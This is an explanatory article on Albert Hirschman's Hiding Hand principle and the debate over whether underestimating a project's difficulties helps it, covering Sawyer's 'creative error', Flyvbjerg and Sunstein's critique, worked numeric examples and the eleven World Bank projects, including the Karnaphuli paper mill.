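# Hirschman's Hiding Hand and the dispute over whether underestimating difficulty helps projects

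## Cost overruns, benefit shortfalls and Sawyer's idea of useful error

The economist Albert O. Hirschman set out the principle of the Hiding Hand in his 1967 essay *The principle of the hiding hand*, after studying development projects that the World Bank had financed. The Hiding Hand is his name for whatever conceals a project's difficulties from its planners. He thought that planners often take on worthwhile projects, such as dams or railways, only because they fail to see how hard the work will be, and that the difficulties, when they come, draw out an ingenuity the planners did not know they had. With some qualifications, he considered their ignorance a good thing. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), and scholars have argued over their evidence since.

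Whether ignorance helped depends on what information the planners had when they approved the project. For a large project, engineers usually estimate the cost, and the sponsors forecast how many people will use it and what that use is worth. Analysts then compare the expected costs and benefits in money to judge whether the project is worth doing, which is called cost-benefit analysis. Finally, a parliament, ministry or company board decides whether to build.

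Suppose a company wants to dig a canal. It estimates the cost at 100 million dollars and the benefits at 120 million. The expected net benefit, benefits minus costs, is 20 million, and the board votes to dig. The canal ends up costing 150 million. Its cost ratio, the actual cost divided by the cost estimated at the decision to build, is 1.50, a 50 percent overrun. Fewer boats use the canal than forecast, and the benefits come to 90 million. The benefit ratio, actual benefit divided by estimated benefit, is 0.75, a 25 percent shortfall. The actual net benefit is minus 60 million.

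Both ratios depend on which estimate is used as the denominator. Flyvbjerg (2005) follows the usual convention in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, dividing the inflation-adjusted construction cost in the accounts at completion by the budget at the decision to build. The convention excludes financing, operation and maintenance costs because comparable figures are hard to find. Data on benefits are even harder to find. Ideally, benefits would be counted over a project's whole life, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein use first-year benefits because many projects have little other data.

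Flyvbjerg rejects the argument, sometimes made, that rough estimates are acceptable because everybody's are rough. If every sponsor understated costs by the same margin, cost-benefit analysis would still rank the best project first, but the margins differ widely between projects, so the order changes. If a rival canal had accurate estimates of 100 million in costs and 115 million in benefits, it would lose to the first canal by 5 million on paper, and the public would forgo a gain of 15 million and take a loss of 60 million. An inaccurate estimate can therefore do harm even when the project's benefits exceed its costs, if it displaces a better project.

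### Error and deceit

One explanation for bad estimates is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of one's own plans even when similar plans have overrun. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote about it in 1979. A planner pictures the work going as intended and gives too little weight to the many ways it could go otherwise. An engineer may know that the last three canals in his county ran late and still schedule his own to finish on time. Flyvbjerg extends the point from schedules to money. People subject to the fallacy sincerely set costs too low and benefits too high, and both mistakes make the project look better. A simple check against reality can reduce the fallacy's effect.

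Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. People do it because projects compete for the same budget, and the one that looks best on paper tends to win. Flyvbjerg calls this lying, in the ordinary sense of making a statement meant to deceive. Few people admit to it in public, but Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, found an exception in Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco. In 2013, when a new transit terminal in the city had gone about 300 million dollars over budget, Brown wrote in a newspaper column that "the first budget is really just a down payment". He advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that there would be no alternative to finding the money to fill it.

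Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, takes Brown's column to express the essence of Hirschman's principle, but the two differ over who is ignorant. Brown wrote that he and his colleagues "always knew" the real cost was far above the estimate, so it was the public that didn't know. In Hirschman's account the planners themselves don't know, and their surprise leads them to look for solutions. When planners know the real cost and hide it, they make the choice for people who don't know it, and the question is whether the deception was right, not whether ignorance was useful. Flyvbjerg says it was not, even if a project needed the deception to get started, because deliberately misinforming a legislature about costs is unethical in most democracies and sometimes unlawful. The remedies also differ, since optimistic planners need to look at how earlier projects went, while sponsors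 who hide the real cost need someone to hold them to account.

A cost ratio looks the same whether the original estimate was a deception or a sincere mistake. The Sydney Opera House cost about fourteen times its original estimate. Flyvbjerg attributes this to Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, who he says deliberately deceived Parliament about the cost to win its approval. According to *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, the decision rested on a poor or non-existent estimate and a partly unspecified design with unsolved technical problems. Both could be true, since an unfinished design makes a low estimate easy to produce and believe. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that much of what looks like deceit is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe the figures that suit their hopes, and they doubt that the people involved can always tell which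 it was.

### Sawyer's paper of 1952

The economic historian John E. Sawyer saw something useful in bad estimates before Hirschman did. In May 1952 he wrote *Entrepreneurial Error and Economic Growth*, a paper he described as a work "in praise of folly". It is about a group of early canals, roads and railways that succeeded even though their promoters had badly misjudged the cost.

Flyvbjerg counts ten to fifteen cases in Sawyer's paper, including the Welland Canal between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario, the Middlesex Canal, the early roads of Ohio, the Troy and Greenfield Railroad and the Panama Canal. Hirschman described them as development projects of the first half of the nineteenth century in the United States, which is slightly inaccurate because the Welland Canal is in Canada and the Panama Canal opened in 1914.

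Sawyer made two claims about these ventures. First, "miscalculation or sheer ignorance" of the cost had been crucial to launching them, because the backers would not have begun had they known the true cost. Second, the promoters had also underestimated demand, by at least as much, so the unexpected traffic made up for the unexpected expense once the work was finished. He called this "creative error".

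The canal company shows how the two claims fit together. Keep the estimates and the cost of 150 million, but let the traffic come in well above the forecast, so that the benefits reach 180 million instead of 90 million. Both ratios are now 1.50. What the board decides depends on which of the true figures it has (amounts in millions of dollars):

| What the board knows | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Decision |
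|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true figure | 100 | 120 | +20 | dig |
| The true cost only | 150 | 120 | −30 | drop it |
| The true cost and the true benefit | 150 | 180 | +30 | dig |

An accurate cost estimate would stop the canal, as Sawyer said, but only if the benefit estimate remained too low. A board that knew both true figures would go ahead. Underestimating the cost helps here only because it offsets the underestimate of demand, and a better traffic forecast would also have led the board to approve the canal, without the risk of underestimating the cost.

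The Troy and Greenfield Railroad was meant to give Boston a second direct route to the West, and it needed a tunnel of 25,574 feet, almost five miles, through the Hoosac range in western Massachusetts. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote in a 2013 *New Yorker* article, excerpted in bobmorris.biz's *Malcolm Gladwell on “Albert O. Hirschman and the power of failure”*, that the tunnel cost more than ten times its budget and that the backers would never have paid for the railway had they known. He added that without it Massachusetts would have been "immeasurably poorer".

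Sawyer's second claim is hard to establish because it needs a measurement. If the tunnel cost ten times its estimate, the benefits had to exceed their own forecast by nearly as much, unless the forecast margin was already enormous. Gladwell gives no such figure. Contemporary evidence does suggest that there was unmet demand for rail freight. *Facts and Figures Concerning the Hoosac Tunnel* (1866), by John J. Piper, a Fitchburg printer who campaigned for the tunnel, reports that the existing line, the Western Railroad, had run out of capacity, and that five hundred carloads of freight for it were stuck at Albany on one day in November 1865. Shares in the Western had sold for 40 dollars around the time the line opened and stood at 130 to 150 dollars when Piper wrote. Some of that rise was Civil War inflation, but investors had plainly expected less of the railway than it delivered. Piper was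 a partisan, though, and a full railway nearby does not prove that a tunnel at ten times the estimated price was worth building. The cost estimates also changed. A newspaper article of 1865 that Piper reprinted put the cost at about three and a quarter million dollars, but digging had been going on for years by then, so that figure cannot stand in for the backers' original estimate.

Whether underestimating difficulty helped at Panama depends on where the account begins. Downsizing Government's *Federal Government Cost Overruns* puts the American construction of the canal at 106 percent over budget, a cost ratio of 2.06, and hardly anyone would now call the canal a mistake. But a French company under Ferdinand de Lesseps had started on the same isthmus in the 1880s and gone bankrupt, so an account that begins with the French must include a large underestimate that ruined the company and its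 shareholders.

Flyvbjerg quotes Sawyer's warnings that the paper was a "marginal and distinctly limited note" about a "quite special kind of case", and that he had left out the failures. Sawyer kept the projects in which a gross error about cost had met an equal or larger error about demand. Choosing successes is enough by itself to produce the pattern he found. A canal with the company's original estimates of 100 million in cost and 120 million in benefit, and a cost ratio of 1.50, can break even only if its benefits reach 150 million, a benefit ratio of 1.25. So every such canal that at least broke even must have had underestimated demand, whatever its promoters were like and whatever the odds were when they started. The sample leaves out the canals that overran and then found no traffic, and one would need to know how many there were before calling the error useful.

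The nineteenth century had plenty of such disappointments. In the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, investors including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters put money into railways for which there was not enough demand. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that they could have learned this from trustworthy figures available at the time. Other projects succeeded without a lucky mistake. According to *Digging the Dirt at Public Expense*, the Erie Canal appears to have been well conceived, and it earned back more than its cost in tolls. None of this refutes Sawyer, who claimed only that useful error had occurred in his cases. He could not easily have gone further in 1952, because there was so little research on errors of this kind. Hufschmidt and Gerin (1970), in *Systematic Errors in Cost Estimates for Public Investment Projects*, still wrote that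 "very little research" existed, and the large samples that now show overruns in about nine out of ten big transport projects came later.

Hirschman focused on a different weakness, that Sawyer gives no reason why the two errors should occur together. He wrote that the underestimate of benefits in Sawyer's paper is unexplained and acts as a deus ex machina, a device brought in from outside to resolve the plot. The same promoter has to be too optimistic about costs and too pessimistic about demand. The planning fallacy would make him too optimistic about both. Strategic misrepresentation would also push both forecasts toward optimism, since a promoter trying to sell a canal would not play down its traffic. When the finance scholars Pruitt and Gitman surveyed managers at Fortune 500 companies, 78.5 percent of respondents said that people requesting investment typically overestimate revenues,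 and 43.0 percent said that they underestimate costs, according to *Appendix C Actors and Processes*. Ignorance does not explain the combination either, because it should produce errors in both directions, with no tendency for large errors about cost to coincide with large errors about demand.

Railways and canals in country that was still being settled created some of their own traffic, which a forecast based on existing trade would miss. Piper names a cutlery firm at Shelburne Falls, with four hundred workers, that promised to double its workforce as soon as the new line reached the town. This effect could partly explain why planners underestimated demand for such projects in that period. But it would apply equally to a railway that came in on budget and one that cost ten times too much, so it gives no reason to expect larger underestimates of cost to come with larger underestimates of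 demand. Hirschman thought the planners' low opinion of their own ability to solve problems provided such a reason.

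## Hirschman's argument of 1967

Hirschman published the argument twice in 1967, in the winter issue of *The Public Interest*, a magazine for policy makers and journalists, and, with slightly different wording, as the first chapter of his book *Development Projects Observed*. He explains in the book's introduction that the other chapters are about how a country can change through the projects it undertakes, even if it starts with poor resources and unhelpful institutions. He wrote the first chapter to ask what, apart from accident, could lead such a country to undertake those projects. He warned that this chapter was more speculative than the others and asked people to read it as a prologue.

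### Two underestimates that cancel out

In several of the projects Hirschman visited, people had run into a serious unforeseen problem and then found a remedy that was also unforeseen. A paper mill, for instance, lost its supply of bamboo and found other materials to pulp. Hirschman asked whether this was luck. He proposed that every project comes with unsuspected threats and unsuspected remedies. He admitted that this proposition was almost trite, and it leaves open whether the remedies are big enough to overcome the threats.

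Hirschman argued that people underestimate their own ingenuity because creativity "always comes as a surprise to us", so nobody can count on it beforehand. A planner can estimate the price of cement but not the savings from an idea that nobody has had yet. When he compares expected costs and benefits, he therefore leaves out his own ingenuity or values it far too low. If he also saw every difficulty ahead, the project would look worse than it is, and he would turn it down even though he and his engineers could have made it work.

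Hirschman argued that a planner may underestimate both the difficulties of a project and his ability to deal with them. If he underestimates both by roughly the same amount, the errors cancel, and he is tricked into taking on a project that he can carry out but would not otherwise have dared to start. Hirschman called this principle the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's Invisible Hand, which leads traders who pursue their own gain to serve the public without meaning to.

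In Sawyer's cases unexpected customers rescued the project. For Hirschman the people working on it do so.

He also thought that people who had been through such an experience would misremember it, telling the story as if they had known the difficulties all along and bravely gone to meet them. He remarked that historians can persuade us that a country stumbled into a war, but we find it intolerable to think that it stumbled into progress. If he was right, managers of successful projects will understate their earlier ignorance in interviews, which makes the principle hard to check by asking them.

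The weak point in Hirschman's reasoning is the step from saying that inventions surprise us to saying that we underestimate them. Nobody can foresee a particular invention, but that doesn't mean nobody can estimate how much inventions will help on average. A company with a research department budgets for discoveries every year without knowing what they will be. A planner who knew that engineers on earlier dams had usually found a way around bad rock could allow for both the rock and the likelihood of getting around it. Hirschman accepts something like this when he says that the Hiding Hand matters most where people have little tradition of solving problems and have not yet made invention routine, and that developed countries need it less.

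### The argument in figures

Hirschman used no algebra, and Hirschman says in the book's introduction that he made no special effort to add up the costs and benefits of the projects he studied. What follows is a reconstruction with invented numbers. Let

- *B* be the planned benefit, 120;
- *C* the planned cost, 100;
- *D* the cost of the hidden difficulty, 50;
- *S* what problem-solving will actually be worth when the difficulty comes, 40;
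- *R* what the planner thinks it would be worth, 10.

The project's actual net benefit is *B* − *C* − *D* + *S*, which is 120 − 100 − 50 + 40, or 10, so it is worth doing. A planner who knows about the difficulty but underrates his ability to solve it calculates *B* − *C* − *D* + *R*, gets −20, and refuses. A planner who doesn't know about the difficulty leaves out both *D* and *R*, calculates *B* − *C*, gets 20, and starts. He gains 10, which is less than he expected but more than the informed planner, who gains nothing.

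The result depends on what the problem-solving turns out to be worth. If it is worth only 20, the ignorant planner loses 10.

| | Problem-solving worth 40 | Problem-solving worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed planner expects | −20, refuses | −20, refuses |
| Ignorant planner expects | +20, starts | +20, starts |
| Actual result of building | +10 | −10 |

Neither planner can tell which column he is in, because the ignorant one does not know the question exists and the informed one rates his problem-solving at 10 in both columns.

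For ignorance to help, the informed planner must refuse and the project must be worth doing. Together these require that

*R* < *D* − (*B* − *C*) < *S*.

The middle term is the part of the difficulty that the project's expected profit doesn't cover, here 50 − 20 = 30. For ignorance to help, problem-solving must be worth more than 30 while the planner thinks it is worth less. With problem-solving worth 40, ignorance helps when *D* lies between 30 and 60. Below 30, the informed planner would have gone ahead anyway, so hiding the difficulty gains nothing. Above 60, the project loses money even after problem-solving, and hiding the difficulty causes the loss. The range exists only because the planner underestimates his problem-solving, and if *R* equalled *S*, hiding the difficulty would never help.

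In the reconstruction, the two errors can offset each other. Suppose the planner sees part of the difficulty and underestimates it by an amount *U*. This error raises his estimate of the net benefit by *U*, while underrating his problem-solving lowers it by *S* − *R*, so the estimate is exactly right when *U* = *S* − *R*, which is 30 in the example. A planner who expected a difficulty of 20 when it was really 50, and who rated his problem-solving at 10 when it was really worth 40, would correctly predict a net benefit of 10. Hirschman writes that the chances of a correct decision improve "up to a point" as the Hiding Hand operates. In the reconstruction, that point is *U* = *S* − *R*, and more ignorance beyond it makes the estimate worse.

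Hirschman gives no reason to expect planners to underestimate a project's difficulties by about as much as they underrate themselves. How much difficulty stays hidden depends on the rock under the dam, the life cycle of bamboo and the mood of the ministry, and how much planners underrate themselves depends on their experience. He explains the underrating, then says that a similar underestimate of the difficulties is "desirable" and, a page later, "required" if feasible projects are to go ahead. That shows only that it would be useful for the errors to match. He had complained that Sawyer's promoters were rescued by unexplained good luck about demand, but his own argument still relies partly on luck, as he more or less concedes when he says that one has to be "rather lucky" to be drawn into ventures whose problems one can solve.

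Hirschman's argument also requires the same person to be too optimistic about the difficulties and too pessimistic about his ability to handle them. Sunstein (2014), in *Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand*, a draft of his foreword to a new edition of the book, connects the blindness to obstacles with the planning fallacy and optimistic bias. Those findings support the claim about difficulties but fit the claim about ability less well, since one would expect a person who thinks he is less exposed to trouble than others to think well of his ability to handle it, too.

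### Why the difficulties have to come late

A planner who discovered the difficulties on the first day of work would stop. The difficulties therefore have to stay hidden until the people in charge have spent so much money, time and prestige that they would rather solve the problem than give up. Hirschman describes people in this position as "caught", and economists call the state lock-in.

Part of the effect comes from sunk costs. Suppose the planner discovers the difficulty after spending some of the 100, which he can't recover. If he stops, he loses what he has spent. If he finishes, he expects, as before, to end up at −20. So he stops if he has spent less than 20 and goes on if he has spent more, even though he still underrates his problem-solving. If he goes on, he finds that his problem-solving is worth 40 and comes out 10 ahead.

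Hirschman thought that people's will to tackle a difficulty grows roughly in proportion to the effort they have already put in, so a problem that would end a project in its first year might be solved quickly in its fifth. In the reconstruction, *S* is therefore not fixed, and it is worth 40 partly because the planner is already committed to the project. He knew this sounded odd to anyone taught that early diagnosis is best, but he thought the experience of development projects supported it.

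Hirschman's evidence was a pair of British colonial ventures in East Africa that started at about the same time. The Groundnut Scheme, a plan to grow peanuts on a huge scale, ran into trouble early and was abandoned after a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda also struggled, because the industry expected to buy its power didn't come. But a dam is hard to abandon, so the electricity board built transmission lines to find customers elsewhere. Two cases can't show much, particularly when one is a farm and the other a dam. Hirschman also did not claim that the station's survival justified building it. He wrote that later administrators were right to ignore money already spent, but that the project as a whole might still deserve a poor mark.

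The same happens in the second column of the table, where problem-solving is worth only 20. Starting was a mistake, but a planner who has spent 50 does better to finish and lose 10 than to stop and lose 50. Lock-in can also keep people going when they should stop. If the difficulty were 150 instead of 50, and problem-solving worth 40, finishing would lose 90. A planner who had spent 50 should then stop, but he might continue to protect his prestige. Hirschman acknowledges this risk of spending more on a failing project when projects are slow, and sets against it an opposite risk in quick ones, that people will not spend more on a project that looks bad but could have turned out well.

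The timing condition affects which projects go ahead. Most farming projects, except irrigation and tree crops, yield a harvest soon after they start, so their troubles show early and their sponsors readily declare them failures. Factories, dams and other public works take years to build, so their sponsors can be too committed to quit by the time troubles appear.

Appearances add to the bias. Hirschman says that factories run into serious technical and managerial trouble when people transplant them to another country, but they look easier to move than schools or farms, which plainly have to suit the place. Planners then choose industry over agriculture because its difficulties are less visible, regardless of which is harder. A country that relied on the Hiding Hand would thus take on more projects than it otherwise would, but the wrong mixture of them. In the reconstruction, two projects with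 the same *B*, *C*, *D* and *S* would get opposite decisions if planners could see *D* for only one of them.

Hirschman advised that projects whose troubles will show early should go to agencies with a long-term commitment to them, and should grow gradually from experimental pilots, so that nobody writes them off too early. This advice does not require anyone to be ignorant of the difficulties, because a pilot project is a way of finding them.

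### How promoters make hard projects look easy

In the account so far, nobody has hidden the difficulties deliberately. But Hirschman thought that promoters had long been dimly aware of the principle and had become good at making daunting projects look attractive to the people who had to approve them. He described two of their techniques.

In pseudo-imitation, promoters present a new and difficult project as a copy of one that succeeded elsewhere. The usual model after the Second World War was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the American federal agency that had dammed the Tennessee River and its tributaries to control floods and generate power. Promoters of river schemes in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India all told the public that they were building another TVA, if possible with a certificate from David Lilienthal, its former chairman. Hirschman noted that river valleys differ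 from one another far more than Coca-Cola bottling plants do, and the schemes needed a great deal of local invention. He thought it a pity that people presented ventures that were nine-tenths local work and one-tenth imitation as the reverse, but sometimes they had to do so to win support.

Pseudo-imitation doesn't work when the task is too obviously new or hard. Promoters can then use the pseudo-comprehensive program, an all-inclusive plan that hides how little the planners know about the solution. They dismiss earlier efforts as piecemeal and list everything that might help. Hirschman's example is a 1951 World Bank and United Nations report on Uruguayan farming, which recommended, among other things, fences, tree planting, new pasture plants, fertilizer, silage, irrigation, weed control, better transport, more research and suitable price policies. Uruguay's farmers had resisted many of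 these for years because they involved hard technical and organizational problems that somebody had to solve first. The report made it seem that experts had the answers and that the government only had to carry them out.

If the experts had known the cure, he argued, they would have proposed something narrower. The long list also gives them an excuse, since nobody can do everything on it and they can blame any failure on whatever the government left out. He thought some broad plans did rest on real understanding. Such a plan spells out how its parts depend on each other and limits how many things people must do at once. He found this in a 1964 plan for new industry around Taranto, Bari and Brindisi in southern Italy, which identified a limited number of supporting businesses, such as toolmakers, that a group of engineering firms would need nearby.

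Hirschman thought the word "implementation" hides how carrying out a project amid much ignorance may often mean "a long voyage of discovery" in matters from technology to politics. Woolcock (2019), a World Bank researcher, put this passage at the head of a working paper.

These techniques blur the line between ignorance and deceit. A promoter who sells an untried river scheme as another TVA may know that it isn't one. Hirschman writes of pretending and camouflage in some places and of self-deception in others, and Sunstein summarizes pseudo-imitation as something that planners "pretend, or think". The arithmetic is the same whether or not the promoter knows. But a promoter who conceals a known difficulty from a board is judging *S* on the board's behalf, with money that isn't his, and he has a strong incentive to judge it generously. That is strategic misrepresentation, even when the project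 deserves to go ahead.

Some difficulties cannot be hidden. A project may require the government to break up a ministry or raise a tax before anything else can happen. Promoters can then exaggerate the benefits instead. In the example, the informed planner sees −20 and refuses, but if somebody persuades him that the benefit will be 150 instead of 120, he sees 10, the true net benefit, and goes ahead. Hirschman says that the planner's lack of confidence calls for one correction or the other, but not both. A planner who overlooks the difficulty and also expects a benefit of 150 will see 50, five times the true figure, and he would be just as likely to see 50 in a project that will lose money. Hirschman wrote that the two errors together had often led to disaster, including bankruptcies and ruinous wars.

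Hirschman thought this explained why large social undertakings so often promise some sort of utopia. The French writer Georges Sorel had believed that people needed inspiring myths to act, and had told them never to compare the results with the myth. Hirschman preferred an image from the Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski, of a desert caravan that sees a mirage of beautiful country and struggles on far enough to reach a tiny waterhole. Without the mirage, the travelers would have given up and died, because they underestimated the strength they had left, as Hirschman's planners underestimate their ingenuity. The image also suggested to him that exaggerated benefits could help even when the cost does not look too high, because people may find it hard to imagine a partial success, such as a waterhole, and need a grander goal to get them moving.

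### A crutch for inexperienced planners

Hirschman called these devices crutches. They let a planner go forward before he is confident enough to look at the risks candidly. He then meets the difficulties, finds that he can cope, and judges the next project more maturely. The Hiding Hand thus leads a risk-averse person to take a risk, and the experience makes him less risk-averse.

In the reconstruction, experience raises *R*. A planner who rated his problem-solving at 10 and found that it was worth 40 will rate it higher next time. Once he rates it above 30, he will accept a project with the same figures even when its difficulty is not hidden from him.

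The Hiding Hand was Hirschman's answer to economists who held that a country must have bold entrepreneurs before it can develop. He thought people could take risks without meaning to and become bold as a result. It was also his answer to the advice that the first ventures in a poor country should be unqualified successes, to spread the spirit of enterprise. He found this advice useless because early ventures are always full of disappointments. He thought a venture that got into unexpected trouble and then unexpectedly out of it might build more confidence, even if its profits were ordinary.

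Hirschman argued that when two projects have similar returns, cost-benefit analysis should probably rank the one that had more trouble higher, because its managers learned more. He compared this to the Christian preference for the repentant sinner over the man who never strayed. By this reasoning, a project that lost money could still be worthwhile if its lessons were worth more than the loss. But lessons don't appear in the accounts, and Hirschman gives no way of measuring them, so a sponsor can claim them for any project that went wrong.

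Hirschman also devoted a section of the essay to the dangers of the Hiding Hand. He argued that as long as planners need it as a crutch, they can't tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so they are more likely to make major errors and start projects that will fail. He therefore wanted them to learn to do without it as quickly as possible.

A planner can also keep using the crutch after he no longer needs it. Suppose he has learned to rate his problem-solving correctly at 40 but still has his projects presented as copies of foreign ones. He comes to a project with a hidden difficulty of 70. If he saw the difficulty, he would calculate 120 − 100 − 70 + 40 = −10 and refuse. Because it is hidden, he sees 20 again and builds. Hiding the difficulty used to offset his underestimate of his own ability, but now it leads him to accept a project he should refuse.

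The two techniques can even prevent the learning that would make them unnecessary. When a scheme that its promoters sold as another TVA succeeds, people give the credit to the TVA, and the engineers who did nine-tenths of the work gain less confidence from the success than they should. In a pseudo-comprehensive program, the people in charge drop most of the original list as they find out what works, and the public remembers the abandoned promises and feels that a successful program failed. In both cases *R* stays low although *S* has turned out to be high.

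Hirschman hoped that his essay would help end the practice. He closed by saying that exposing these "mechanisms of self-deception" might persuade planners to give up the crutches as soon as they could. He meant the essay to make planners less ignorant, so citing it as a reason to skip a feasibility study contradicts its purpose.

### What he claimed and what he praised

Hirschman writes in the essay that people are "apt to" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they will turn out to be. In the book, as Flyvbjerg quotes it, the word is "typically", and Flyvbjerg concludes that the principle is supposed to hold in more cases than not. But "typically" describes how people come to start things. Hirschman is more guarded in the essay about what happens next. Once stuck, people attack the difficulties and "sometimes even succeed", and in some of his cases, though not all, it would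 have been unfortunate to know the difficulties in advance. His claim in the essay is therefore that underestimating difficulty is common, which few people would dispute, and that creativity sometimes makes up for it. Sunstein, summarizing the book, writes that people succeed "often", a stronger claim than Hirschman makes in the essay.

Hirschman still invited the stronger reading. He said that he might have found "a general principle of action", and according to Flyvbjerg he first called it the theory of providential ignorance. Flyvbjerg argues that it is a theory, with testable causes and predictions. Sunstein suggests that Hirschman was describing a mechanism, something that can happen, rather than a hypothesis about what usually happens. On Sunstein's reading, average project outcomes can't refute the claim, but the claim also gives the sponsor of a new dam no reason to expect that unforeseen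 difficulties will be overcome.

Hirschman offered the Hiding Hand "limited praise", which applies only as long as planners underestimate their own ability to solve problems. If they judge that ability accurately or too highly, his argument gives no reason to hide a project's difficulties from them.

Hirschman was inconsistent about how widely people underrate their creativity. If creativity *always* comes as a surprise, then everybody underrates it, including people in rich countries, and experience will not cure them. If the cause is a lack of confidence that experience can cure, then the principle applies only to certain countries at a certain stage. His claim to generality relies on the first version, while his account of learning and most of his caveats rely on the second. His own examples, in which people did learn, better support the second version. He returns to it at the end of the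 essay, where he calls the lack of confidence a specific and, he hopes, temporary infirmity of some societies.

Some of Hirschman's readers at the World Bank wanted to use the idea anyway. Andy Kamarck, who headed its Economics Department, told Hirschman in a message that Flyvbjerg quotes that the chapter had partly relieved his unease at the thought that modern appraisal techniques would have prevented much of the world's existing development. Kamarck hoped that, with more work on the ideas, economists could avoid holding projects back in future. But it's hard to see how an appraiser could apply the principle. He can't decide to overlook a difficulty he has already found, and if he hides it from the board, Hirschman's argument about ignorance no longer applies. According to Alacevich's *Visualizing Uncertainties, or How Albert Hirschman and the World Bank Disagreed* (2014), the Bank had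 expected Hirschman to examine its projects and advise it on making them easier to measure, control and replicate. Many people there were disappointed with his conclusions, mainly because they found them impractical.

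## The eleven World Bank projects behind the argument

Hirschman collected his evidence on a tour from July 1964 to August 1965, according to *O princípio da mão escondida no processo de desenvolvimento*, Bianchi's 2014 introduction to a reprint of the essay in a Brazilian journal. He read files at the World Bank's headquarters in Washington, then spent two to five weeks at each of eleven Bank-supported projects, talking to the people who had proposed, built, financed and run them, and to the projects' customers.

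Hirschman explains in the book's introduction that he and the Bank's staff chose the projects by two criteria. Together they had to cover different regions and parts of the economy, and each needed a long history, if possible with several years of operation. These were the eleven:

| Country | Project |
|---|---|
| El Salvador | Hydroelectric station on the Lempa river |
| Ecuador | Highways in Guayas province |
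| Peru | San Lorenzo irrigation scheme |
| Uruguay | Pasture improvement across the country |
| India | Damodar Valley river development |
| Pakistan | Karnaphuli pulp and paper mill, in what is now Bangladesh |
| Thailand | Irrigation from the Chao Phya river |
| Italy | Irrigation schemes in the south |
| Uganda | Power transmission and distribution from the Owen Falls station |
| Ethiopia | Telecommunications across the country |
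| Nigeria | Railway modernization and a 300-mile extension to Bornu |

Hirschman expected critics to call the sample biased because the Bank insists on high standards and picks only the best ventures. He answered that all eleven projects had run into serious problems. That addresses the worry that the projects were too easy, but his second criterion, several years of operation, tended to exclude projects that their owners had abandoned early because of such problems.

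Flyvbjerg reports that Bank officials encouraged Hirschman to enlarge the sample, but Hirschman declined because he wanted to visit every project himself. At his pace, fifty projects would have taken two to five years of fieldwork. Later writers often overlooked how few projects he had visited. Flyvbjerg found that the philosopher Jon Elster credited Hirschman with "numerous case studies", and that another author credited him with "many projects analyzed".

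Hirschman thought that auditing the eleven projects' costs and benefits would do little to improve anyone's judgment of new projects. A new project combines situations from many old ones, so he thought people could learn more from those situations than from each project's totals. This is reasonable for finding problems that recur, but the Hiding Hand is partly a claim about total costs and benefits, since ignorance helped only if the project turned out to be worth its full cost.

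### The bamboo at Karnaphuli

The essay opens with the paper mill on the Karnaphuli river, in the Chittagong Hill Tracts. Pakistan's state Industrial Development Corporation founded it to make paper from the bamboo forests upstream. Banglapedia's *Karnafuli Paper Mills* gives the cost as 67.57 million rupees and the workforce as three thousand, and says people called it the biggest paper mill in Asia. It began production in 1953 and had some technical and managerial trouble. It was running better by 1959, when a private company took over the management, but the bamboo flowered soon afterwards.

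The bamboo flowers only once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. Botanists knew that it would grow back from seed, but nobody knew that the dead stalks would fall apart on their way down the river, which made them useless for pulp, or that the new shoots would take years to reach commercial size. The variety that died had supplied about 85 percent of the mill's raw material.

The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up an organization to collect bamboo from villages all over East Pakistan, where boats could carry it cheaply. They also cut other timber in the Hill Tracts, started research on fast-growing trees, and got permission to plant six square miles with the more promising ones. Hirschman concluded that the crisis might eventually give the mill a wider range of raw materials. The planners had overestimated the bamboo supply and had not suspected there were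 alternatives. He modeled his principle on this pair of errors.

Hirschman called the flowering "probably unforeseeable", though planners could perhaps have foreseen the risk, if not the date. If a bamboo flowers about every 60 years and nobody knows when it last did so, the chance that it will flower in a factory's first seven years is about 12 percent, and in the first thirty years about 50 percent. Hirschman thought planners who had known of the trouble ahead "probably would never have touched" the project. They might instead have planted other trees at the start, so that some were ready when the bamboo died. In the earlier reconstruction the difficulty costs 50 whether or not the planner knows of it, but at Karnaphuli advance knowledge could have reduced that cost. Even a planner with little faith in his own ingenuity might then have gone ahead.

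The diversification did take place. Bhuiyan (1980), in *The Pulp and Paper Situation in Bangladesh*, reported that the mill was using bamboo and wood, that it had leased 241 square miles of mostly bamboo forest, and that the government was growing two species of pulpwood tree for it. Bhuiyan, who was executive director of the Karnaphuli complex, thought this solved the supply problem. He also noted that the mill needed modernizing to regain its rated capacity.

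The mill ran efficiently and earned significant profits for its first 25 to 30 years, according to Paper Market's *Karnaphuli Paper Mill set for Tk36,000cr revival plan*, which reprints a Bangladeshi newspaper report. Hasan's *Is Karnaphuli Paper Mills going bust?* (2019) recounts that it kept a good share of the market until the 1990s, then lost ground to private mills. In the financial year ending in 2004, it still sold 28,917 tonnes, close to its capacity of 30,000, and made a gross profit of 39 million taka. But The Daily Star's *Karnaphuli Paper Mill now a losing concern* (2005) reported a loss for the following six months.

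Then the mill ran short of raw material again. The Financial Express' *Production of KPM hampered due to lack raw-materials* (2008) reported that daily output had fallen from 110 tonnes to between 20 and 30 because suppliers had too little bamboo and pulpwood, although the government had created a forestry division mainly to supply this mill. The mill later stopped collecting bamboo and softwood while still owing its contractors 100 million taka, according to The Daily Star's *Raw materials rotting away*. By about 2024 it was making only 2,000 to 6,000 tonnes a year from waste paper and imported pulp, the same stopgap it had used in the 1960s, and had lost some 4.5 billion taka in ten years. Officials blamed corruption, political interference and a failure to repair the machinery. The mill is still open, and in August 2026 the chairman of the state corporation that owns it said the government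 would not shut it down, as Daily Observer's *Govt plans to raise KPM production* (2026) reported.

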